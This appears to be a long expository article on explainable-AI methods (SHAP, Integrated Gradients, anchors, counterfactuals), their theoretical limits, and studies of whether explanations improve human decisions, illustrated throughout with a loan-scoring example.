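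Many estimators sample in pairs, running each combination of features together with its opposite, in which every feature is switched the other way. Researchers had long known that this reduces the error, and Fumagalli and colleagues explained why by proving that the Shapley value depends only on the differences within such pairs. In the loan example, the paired outputs are 0.10 with 0.60 and 0.40 with 0.50. The attribution to debt is half the sum of the two differences, (−0.50 − 0.10)/2 = −0.30. Their estimator, OddSHAP, models only these differences. With about 100 runs per feature, it had the best average rank of 11 methods on eight tasks. On crime data with 101 features, its error was about a twentieth of the error from sampling random orders.

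Choosing combinations based on earlier results can also save runs, but the choosing takes time. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cut that extra time by a factor of up to 1,634 compared with an earlier adaptive method. The approach now beats fixed sampling schemes when a single run takes about a tenth of a second or longer and a few thousand runs are enough. It would therefore help more with a large neural network than with a fast credit model.

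For tree models, software can use the structure of the trees instead of sampling. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes two common variants. Background SHAP compares the applicant with an explicit set of reference records. Path-dependent SHAP instead uses counts of how many training cases went down each branch, which are stored in the trees. It takes less computation and most people use it, but it can give different explanations for two equivalent trees. Wettenstein and colleagues made the path-dependent variant between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast on ordinary processors, and the widely used tree library XGBoost has merged their code. The popular shap package calls XGBoost's code for this variant, so many users will get the faster version without changing anything.

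Background SHAP, the more transparent variant, is also getting faster to compute. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) gives an algorithm whose running time grows with the sum of the number of applicants and the number of reference records, rather than with their product, as in a direct calculation. Computing time is therefore becoming a weaker reason for a bank to use the path-dependent variant when it wants to say exactly whom it compared the applicant with.

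Wettenstein and colleagues list uses of SHAP on tree models in fields including finance, medicine and law enforcement. Some researchers train a tree model to imitate another kind of model and run SHAP on the imitation. The attributions are exact for the imitation, but they apply to the original only as far as the two models behave alike.

### Compared with whom?

The attributions of −0.30 and −0.20 account for the difference between the applicant's score of 0.10 and the reference applicant's score of 0.60. Choosing a different reference applicant changes the attributions, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. If the reference applicant has low debt but the same missed payments, and scores 0.50, debt accounts for the whole difference of 0.40. If the reference applicant has equally high debt but no missed payments, and scores 0.40, missed payments account for the whole difference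 of 0.30.

In practice the reference is often a background dataset of many people. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) showed that each feature's attribution is then the average of its attributions from comparisons with each person separately. If the background data consisted of the three reference people above, debt would get about −0.23 and missed payments −0.17. These sum to −0.40, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.10 and the average reference score of 0.50. The average can hide that debt accounts for the whole gap in one comparison and none of it in another.

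Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in simulated credit records. One applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and was using 53% of the available revolving credit (such as credit cards). When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had just passed, the delinquency was the largest factor. When the comparison was with people who had passed with more similar payment histories, and who used 27% of their credit on average, revolving credit use was the largest factor. A bank could truthfully give this applicant either one as the main reason.

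The right comparison therefore depends on what the person asking wants to know. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that a comparison with the average prediction answers the question "why this score and not the average one?", even though there may be no possible applicant who would get the average score. *Do not explain without context* (2021) explains one applicant's score by comparing it with the scores of all applicants, of those who defaulted and of those who repaid, and treats the three explanations as answers to different questions. A refused applicant probably wants to know what separates them from people who got the loan, so recently approved applicants seem a better reference than the whole population.

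Running SHAP for longer doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that changing the background data changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. More samples would only make the estimate for a given set of background data more precise.

Developers also have to decide what to do when features are related. SHAP estimates how a model would score an applicant if only some of their features were known, so it has to fill in the others. The conditional approach draws them from people who resemble the applicant in the known features, while the interventional approach draws them from the reference group regardless of the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two approaches give the same result only when the features are independent.

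Merrick and Taly use a toy example of a moving company's hiring model to show how explanations can go wrong. The model recommends every man and no women. Its inputs include whether an applicant is good at lifting, but it does not use this information. In the example data, 90% of applicants are men, so the average output is 0.9, and a man who lifts well gets 1.0. The conditional approach divides the difference of 0.10 equally between sex and lifting, because everyone in the data who lifts well is a man. The interventional approach attributes all of it to sex.

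Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional approach is the right one. This seems correct for someone checking whether a model discriminates, since the conditional approach makes a model that decides only by sex look partly reasonable. The drawback of the interventional approach is that mixing two people's details can produce a record that nobody could have. For example, credit utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only the balance would make the three figures inconsistent. Sudjianto and Burakov deal with this by always replacing the balance, limit and utilisation together.

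Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. SHAP's formal properties ensure that attributions add up to the correct total, but two attributions can both do this and still give different main factors, as in Sudjianto and Burakov's example. Some users overestimate what these properties ensure. For example, *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026), which uses SHAP to explain predictions of default, states that they ensure fairness and reliability.

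### Integrated Gradients: a gradual path for neural networks

Computing Shapley values for images takes many runs of the model. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so even a single ordering of them takes 10,000 runs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed Integrated Gradients, which usually needs between 20 and 300 runs.

The method uses gradients, which a neural network's software can calculate directly. The gradient at the input itself isn't enough. Suppose a model's score falls as debt rises to £50,000 and then stays flat. For someone who owes £80,000, the gradient is zero, although debt has lowered the score a great deal. Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline input x′, such as a completely black image, and moving in a straight line to the actual input x. It calculates the gradient at many points along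 the way, averages them, and multiplies the average for each feature by the total change in that feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the actual input x. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), as Shapley values do. Software approximates the integral with a sum, so Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions add up to roughly this difference, and using more steps if they don't.

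"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applied its method, integrated gradients, to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The method gives each pixel an attribution, a score for how much it contributed to the network's output. The attributions concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions. They were positive around the edges of the lesions and negative inside, which indicated that the network was responding to the boundaries. A specialist could use this to judge whether to trust a borderline grade.

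The choice of baseline also matters, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. A feature that is the same in both always gets an attribution of zero. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets no attribution even if the network depends on it. The bank could not use the method on its boosted trees, because a tree's output stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

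Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same model and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. A lender might calculate one limit of £100,000 from income and another of £300,000 from the value of a home, then offer the smaller. With a baseline of zero for both limits, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole £100,000 to income, because the income limit is the smaller one at every point on the path. The Shapley value attributes £50,000 to each, because the offer stays at zero until both limits have changed, whichever changes first. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. A borrower who wants a larger offer would find the Integrated Gradients result more useful, since only a higher income limit would increase the offer.

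### Anchors: what is enough to settle the decision

Attributions give a number for each feature but don't say how far the explanation extends to other people. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, designed a method that gives a rule instead. A rule A is an anchor for a case x if it applies to x and

P( f(z) = f(x) given that A applies to z ) ≥ τ

where z is a randomly altered version of the case, f is the model's decision and τ is usually 0.95. In other words, as long as the conditions in the rule hold, changing everything else leaves the decision the same at least 95% of the time.

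The search starts with an empty rule and tries adding each possible condition. It runs the model on altered cases to estimate which addition makes the decision most predictable, keeps that one, and repeats until the rule passes the threshold. If several rules pass, the method selects the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of altered cases it applies to.

An anchor is a set of conditions under which a model almost always makes the same prediction, whatever the other inputs are. For a model of 400 boosted trees that predicted whether loans would go bad, one anchor for a bad loan was a FICO credit score of 649 or less. An anchor for a good loan combined a score between 649 and 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, an anchor for rearrest included being male and black, and Ribeiro and colleagues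 concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

In the loan example, high debt is an anchor for refusal, at least across the four versions in the table. The bank refuses an applicant with high debt whether or not they have missed payments. Missed payments are not an anchor, because an applicant who has missed payments still gets the loan if their debt is low.

The Alan Turing Institute lists some practical limits of anchors. The method has to divide continuous features such as income into ranges, which can create arbitrary cut-offs. It needs many runs of the model, and it may find no suitable rule if the threshold is strict or the model is very complex. Ribeiro and colleagues add that anchors may be longer for cases near the boundary between two decisions. These are often the cases in which an applicant most wants a clear answer.

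### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that flips the decision

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. The paper proposes these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one later, without having to learn how the model works.

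To find one, they keep the model fixed and search for a new input x′ that gives the desired output y′ while staying as close as possible to the real input x:

minimise over x′: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough. The second is a distance:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how much people typically differ on it. If the MAD is £4,000 for debt and one for missed payments, owing £4,000 less is the same distance as having one fewer missed payment. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only a few features, which makes them easier to explain.

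Wachter and colleagues show why the distance must be chosen carefully. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search produced fractional values for race. When they restricted race to its two valid values, the search returned impossible earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. With the distance above, it returned sensible changes in the exam score. For black students, it also changed their race to white, which revealed that the predictions depended on race.

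The counterfactual for the loan applicant is a lower debt. With the reference applicant's level of debt, the applicant would have scored 0.50, above the cut-off of 0.45, and the bank would have approved the loan. Removing the missed payments instead would have given a score of only 0.40, and the bank would still have refused. A somewhat smaller reduction in debt might also have been enough, since 0.50 is more than the applicant needed.

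According to the Shapley values, missed payments account for two-fifths of the gap between the two applicants, yet the counterfactual doesn't include them. Both explanations are correct, because the counterfactual depends on the cut-off and the Shapley values only divide up the difference between two scores. If the cut-off were 0.35, removing either problem would be enough, and if it were 0.55, the applicant would have to remove both. The attributions would be −0.30 and −0.20 in both cases.

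An applicant who plans to apply again will probably find the counterfactual more useful, because it identifies a change that would reverse the decision. Someone checking the file for mistakes may need the attribution. If the missed payments belonged to a different person with the same name, the attribution would show that they had lowered the score, but this counterfactual would give the applicant no reason to check them.

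A decision usually has many possible counterfactuals, such as a large cut in debt or a smaller cut combined with a higher income. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several and considering which features a person can change. The mathematically closest counterfactual may be of little use if it requires the applicant to be five years older.

### Describing the model is different from explaining default

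All five methods describe how the model behaves, not why people fail to repay loans. A model may lower the score for missed payments because, in the past cases, people who had lost their jobs both missed payments and later defaulted. An applicant who missed payments because a bank set up a direct debit wrongly would get the same deduction. The attribution of −0.20 would accurately describe the score, even though the bank's error doesn't make this applicant more likely to default.

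Sarpong and Commey say that mistaking attributions for causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses. An attribution measures how the model's output differs from its output for a chosen reference. It supports a causal claim about the world only with further assumptions, which researchers rarely state. Despite its name, the interventional approach to SHAP intervenes only on the model's inputs.

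An attribution may not measure how much a feature helps to predict default. Sudjianto and Burakov consider a credit file in which two fields record the same delinquency. Each field adds no information once the lender knows the other, but a method that averages over the orders in which features are added still divides the delinquency's contribution equally between them. Similarly, a model may lower an applicant's score a lot for high credit use, even though credit use helps little in predicting default once the lender knows the payment history.

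They therefore propose measuring the information separately. Suppose the default rate is 10% among people who match an applicant in everything except revolving credit, and adding the applicant's revolving credit details raises the estimate to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. The weight of the evidence from those details is the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81. The calculation needs no reference applicant, and its result can be small for a feature with a large attribution. It still doesn't establish that the credit use causes default.

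Counterfactuals have the same limit. Wachter and colleagues chose not to rely on causal models because these are difficult to build and people can check their data for errors without one. Their method can change several inputs at once, but it treats them as independent, and in real life a change in one often changes another. For example, the loan applicant might clear the debt by taking a lower-paid job that comes with a lump sum, but their income, another input, would then fall.

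In medicine, the misunderstanding could affect treatment. Wachter and colleagues trained a second network to predict the risk of diabetes. According to one of its counterfactuals, a woman's risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3. This correctly describes what the network would calculate from a different insulin level, but a doctor would need separate medical evidence to know whether changing her insulin level would make her less likely to develop diabetes.

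## How far can explanations made afterwards be trusted?

An attribution doesn't show how the model would score a different input. An applicant who learns that debt lowered their score by 0.20 will probably conclude that paying off some debt would raise it, but researchers have proved that, for complex models, such predictions can be no better than guesses. Post hoc explanations are more dependable for developers, who can check them by running the model again, than for applicants, who usually can't.

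### Why an attribution may not predict the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every attribution method that is both complete and linear, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and the average reference output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

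To see the problem, take two models that score applicants on debt alone. The applicant owes £20,000 and the reference applicant owes £5,000.

| Debt | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 (reference) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| £15,000 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| £17,000 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| £20,000 (applicant) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Any complete method gives debt an attribution of −0.20 in both models, because debt accounts for the whole gap between the applicant's score and the baseline score. But paying off £3,000 would raise the applicant's score by 0.04 in model A and lower it by 0.06 in model B.

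A lender could rule out model B by training its model so that more debt never raises the score. That still allows a model whose score drops to 0.40 by the time debt reaches £15,000 and then stays flat. Debt's attribution is again −0.20, but paying off £3,000 doesn't change the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the same thing happens with many features. For any attribution and any behaviour close to the applicant's own values, a rich enough class of models contains one that has both. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough. Suppose someone uses attributions to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a higher income would raise the score. Across all models in the class, their guaranteed success rates satisfy

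rate of correct "no" answers ≤ 1 − rate of correct "yes" answers

If a person is guaranteed to be right at least 80% of the time when the answer is yes, the guarantee when the answer is no can therefore be no higher than 20%. Tossing a coin is just as good, since it guarantees 50% in each case.

Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's survival results. That doesn't follow in general, because effects that cancel out can also produce a zero.

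The theorem describes the worst case across a whole class of models, including strange ones that training might never produce. It concerns only the effects of changing the input, so a SHAP value can still correctly divide the gap between two scores. In a linear model, attributions do reveal the effect of changing the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary trained models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (including one on credit approval) and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better than random guessing on some of the tables, but no method did so on the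 images. The tests did not include boosted trees, which many credit models use, so they are only indirect evidence about those models.

Running the model on changed inputs avoids the problem. The bank can find out what paying off £3,000 would do by entering a debt of £17,000, which takes one run. Broader questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 are enough to check whether 5% changes in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. The check would catch over 90% of sensitive models and raise no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works best for narrow questions.

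### Two features that carry the same information

Suppose the bank records both the income that applicants declare and the income shown in their salary payments, and the two are nearly identical. One model relies on declared income and another on salary payments. If the models are equally accurate, comparing their accuracy can't tell us which feature matters more.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

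- It is faithful, meaning that it matches what each model relies on.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when the bank retrains the model.
- It decides every pair of features, with no ties.

The proof is short. A ranking that orders every pair must put one of the two incomes above the other. If the ranking is stable, it puts the same income first for both models, so it is wrong for one of the models.

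Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, income and debt-to-income ratio can each rank first in about half of 20 retrainings, so the reason given in a refusal letter would depend on a random number used in training. They recommend averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order keeps changing. However, one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset still swapped places 29.8% of the time with 25 models and needed 50.

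Averaging is a good way to learn what this type of model tends to rely on. It is less suitable for the refusal letter, because the bank used one particular model to refuse the applicant. If that model used declared income, a ranking with declared income first is correct, even if the next version would reverse it. The average could give a high rank to a feature that played almost no part in the decision.

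Explanations can also depend on the type of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared the SHAP rankings of models that made the same predictions, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means that two models put the features in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Models of the same type mostly agreed on the rankings, but tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones.

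This is partly because trees can represent combinations of features, such as the extra 0.20 that the bank's boosted trees subtract for high debt and missed payments together. A linear model has no such extra term, and Thackshanaramana argues that more data would not close the gap. But the correlation covers all features, including minor ones, so 35.4% isn't the share of people whose main reason would change.

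### What the recipient already knows about the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a person can learn from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. They start with all the models that the person considers possible. The applicant's score of 0.10 rules out every model that would have given a different score. The explanation then rules out every remaining model that would have had a different explanation. It is informative if this also narrows down how the model might treat other people:

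P( predictions possible on S after the explanation ⊊ predictions possible on S before it ) > 0

Here S is a random sample of other people, and ⊊ means the explanation has ruled out at least one combination of predictions for them. Whether this holds depends on how complicated the model might be.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | The gradient is limited in size and can only change gradually |
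| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, if a closer counterfactual might exist | The depth is limited, or this is certainly the closest one |

The SHAP values for an applicant depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with that applicant. A deep enough decision tree can put those inputs on tiny separate branches, so the SHAP values don't determine how it treats everyone else. Explaining any finite number of cases doesn't solve this problem.

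The result applies even to additive models if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged. In an additive model, a SHAP value gives the height of one curve at one point, relative to that curve's average, whereas a loan officer with an Explainable Boosting Machine can see the whole curve.

Real models have a maximum depth, so their explanations are usually informative in this sense, but they may contain very little information. The proof for trees uses samples with more people than the tree has end points, and a tree of depth 20 can have over a million end points. Günther and colleagues accept that an informative explanation isn't necessarily useful. They suggest adding facts about how simple or stable the model is. For example, the bank could say that the applicant would have got the loan with any debt below £8,000, instead of giving a single debt level that would have worked.

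Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that an understandable explanation will differ from the model on some inputs. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proved this for any explanation much simpler than the model, where a function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The inputs where they differ may be rare or unimportant. Rao also showed that an explanation for a limited region of inputs can be much simpler than one for the whole model and still be accurate there.

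### When explanations of the same case disagree

Explanation methods often rank the features differently for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey describe a study by Krishna and colleagues, which compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable. Since many of these methods measure different quantities, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that the methods being compared explain the same output, use the same reference and have run for long enough. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks is a real conflict. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives one list of reasons and doesn't know which quantity it describes.

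*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that counterfactual methods can also give widely different valid answers for the same person, because they define the smallest change needed to alter a decision differently.

A single method can also give different explanations for the same prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* kept the model and the person fixed and ran SHAP five times, drawing 100 new reference people each time. For one type of neural network, the top-ranked feature stayed first in 96–97% of runs on German credit and diabetes data, but in only 70.2% on a larger credit dataset. The attributions barely changed, but several features had similar attributions, so small changes reordered them. This also happened for very high-confidence predictions.

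The bank could hide the problem by always using the same 100 reference people. The order would then be repeatable, but it would still depend partly on who happened to be in the sample. The paper recommends running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. Replacing the reference people with averages of similar groups made the results more consistent between runs, but the top three often differed from those found using the full data.

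Small changes in the input can matter even more, depending on the method. Suppose a model calculates

score = 0.60 − 0.01d + 0.001 × sin(100d)

where d is debt in thousands of pounds. The last term is a ripple that never moves the score by more than 0.001. But the gradient swings between −0.11 and +0.09, and two applicants whose debts differ by £31 can be at opposite extremes, with scores only 0.0003 apart. By one gradient, more debt lowers the score, and by the other it raises it. SHAP would give the two applicants almost the same attribution, because debt is the only feature and their scores are almost equal.

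*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites a 2018 finding that the results of LIME and several other attribution methods can vary greatly. In its own experiment on artificial data, a check based on SHAP gave more stable results than the same check based on LIME.

### Tests in which the right answer is known

Agreement between methods doesn't show that any of them is right. Some researchers therefore create data from a known rule and check whether an explanation recovers it. But a model trained on the data may have learned something else. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by building the models by hand, so the correct attributions follow from the model itself.

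*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) tested LIME on artificial data in which three features determined the answer and seven others were noisy mixtures of those three. It trained a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and compared LIME's top three features with the true three and with the forest's own ranking. When the mixtures contained little noise, LIME matched the forest much better than it matched the true features, because the forest was relying on the mixtures. LIME matched both about equally well only when the mixtures were at least 70% noise.

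Scoring LIME against the true features would have counted its correct description of the forest as an error. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) guards against this in its tests of LIME and SHAP on six decision models by planting rules and counting only the cases in which a model actually follows them.

### Why explanations can't certify that a model is fair

Two applicants who differ only in ethnicity might both get a loan, even though the model counts debt more heavily against one of them. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, use an example like this to argue that auditors should compare the explanations for a model's decisions across groups, as well as the decisions. Under their criterion, the distribution of explanations among people with the same relevant features should not depend on their group.

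They also argue that no post hoc method can certify this using only inputs and outputs, because a fair model and an unfair one can have identical explanations. They only sketch the proof, but the conclusion fits with the other limits on what attributions reveal. A suspicious explanation gives an auditor reason to investigate, but a reassuring one isn't enough to clear the model. A model's owner can also make its explanations misleading.

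Even an honest audit may no longer hold once a lender retrains its model, whether or not the data change. Caraker and colleagues consider a postcode that acts as a proxy for race and carries much the same information as income. An audit of one model's SHAP ranking would flag the postcode about half the time, depending on the random numbers used in training. They call the result a coin flip, which seems too strong for a model already in use, since the audit may be right about what that model relies on. An auditor can test the current model more directly by changing applicants' postcodes and running it again.

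### Where attributions still help

These methods demonstrably work for some tasks. For an additive model, SHAP gives exactly how far each feature's curve is above or below its average. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that gradients correctly show whether an output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. In the random forest experiment, LIME detected the model's reliance on redundant features, which a developer would want to know about.

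Günther and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations can be useful for exploring data and debugging, though they don't test this. Better evidence comes from the newsgroup classifier, which LIME showed was relying on the word "Posting". A developer can check this by deleting the word from some messages and seeing whether the predictions change, so a misleading attribution wastes only a few minutes. But an applicant who acts on a misleading attribution may not find out it was wrong until the bank refuses them again.

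## Do explanations help people make better decisions with AI?

A loan officer who sees an approval score of 0.10 has to decide whether to accept it. An explanation could help by making it easier to tell when the model is wrong. In experiments, people usually make better decisions with an AI model than without one, but adding an explanation improves their decisions only slightly on average. Some explanations have helped much more, probably because people could check them against the case they were deciding.

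### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

Experiments on explanations measure trust, agreement or accuracy, which are easy to confuse. Trust is how much people believe in the model, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Agreement is how often people follow the model's output. Accuracy is how often the final decision is correct, which matters most to an applicant or a patient. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of medical studies, found only five that measured all three.

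Over-reliance means following a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Suppose a bank tests two groups of loan officers on 100 past loans with known outcomes. The model predicts 80 of them correctly. One group sees only the model's predictions, and the other also sees explanations.

| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (out of 80) | 72 | 76 |
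| Wrong answers followed (out of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| Agreement | 84% | 92% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

The explanations make officers agree with the model more, but they make no more correct decisions. They reject four fewer right answers and accept four more wrong ones. For any yes-or-no decision,

share of correct decisions = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 − o)

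where a is the model's accuracy, u is the under-reliance rate and o is the over-reliance rate. With an accurate model, u counts for much more than o. An explanation can then improve decisions just by making people more compliant, even if it doesn't help them spot a single error.

The choice of test cases can therefore determine the result. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so every extra agreement with the AI counted as an extra correct decision, and the study couldn't detect over-reliance.

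### Transparent models and biased models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can see exactly how a model works. In the study, 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Some saw the model's formula and its predictions, while others saw only the predictions. The formula had either two features or eight.

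People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden, although following it would have made them more accurate.

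Seeing the formula also made it harder to catch a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who saw the formula stayed closer to this price than people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. The formula was the model itself, so even a completely faithful explanation doesn't ensure that people will notice errors.

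*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test with 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw some predictions from a standard AI model and some from a systematically biased one. About half of them also saw explanations based on the chest X-ray. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change in accuracy from that level, in percentage points.

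| AI model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations reduced the loss by about two points, which could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but even 7.2 points would not have made up for the bias. Most of the loss remained even though the explanations gave clinicians the clue they needed. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

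### How much an explanation adds on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies. People who saw AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who saw the predictions alone by only 0.09. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is ten percentage points, these are gains of about five points and one point.

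Even the smaller figure may be too high. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the gain over predictions alone was 0.05, which could be due to chance, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could also be due to chance. Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it fits the task. A counterfactual might suit someone exploring how a model behaves but distract someone who has to classify a case quickly.

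Results vary a lot between individual medical studies. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the model. The last increase was not statistically significant. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, cites a study of clinicians in which explanations improved overall performance, counting both the right recommendations they accepted and the wrong ones they rejected.

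The evidence is less clear for lending. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which covers tasks such as predicting loan repayment, describes the evidence on feature-based explanations as inconclusive. Many of the experiments use online participants with little at stake, so they provide only indirect evidence about loan officers, recruiters or benefit caseworkers.

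### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its predictions in fluent prose, which most people find easier to read than a chart of attributions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations lead to better decisions. In the study, 320 online participants predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three groups also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

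None of the explanations significantly changed how many decisions people got right. People who saw the neutral explanation followed the AI more often than people who saw only the prediction. An analysis the researchers had not planned in advance indicated that much of this extra agreement was with wrong predictions. About 30% of participants who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation beat the AI's accuracy, compared with about 23% of those who saw persuasive explanations, though this difference could be due to chance.

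*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a large benefit from explanations on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants got 48.5% right when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation, which was better than the AI's own 60%. With explanations, they followed 89.2% of the AI's right answers and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong, the best result on both measures. Explanations written by experts helped less, raising the score only to 55.5%.

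The difference between the two tasks may explain the different results. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. A person's age and education aren't enough to tell for certain whether they earn more than $50,000, so a plausible argument for the wrong answer is hard to fault. Lending is more like predicting income, because the application form doesn't show for certain whether the applicant will repay.

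Radiologists also did better with step-by-step reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw advice from GPT-4 in different formats.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
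|---|---|---|
| Short answer with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (could be chance) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

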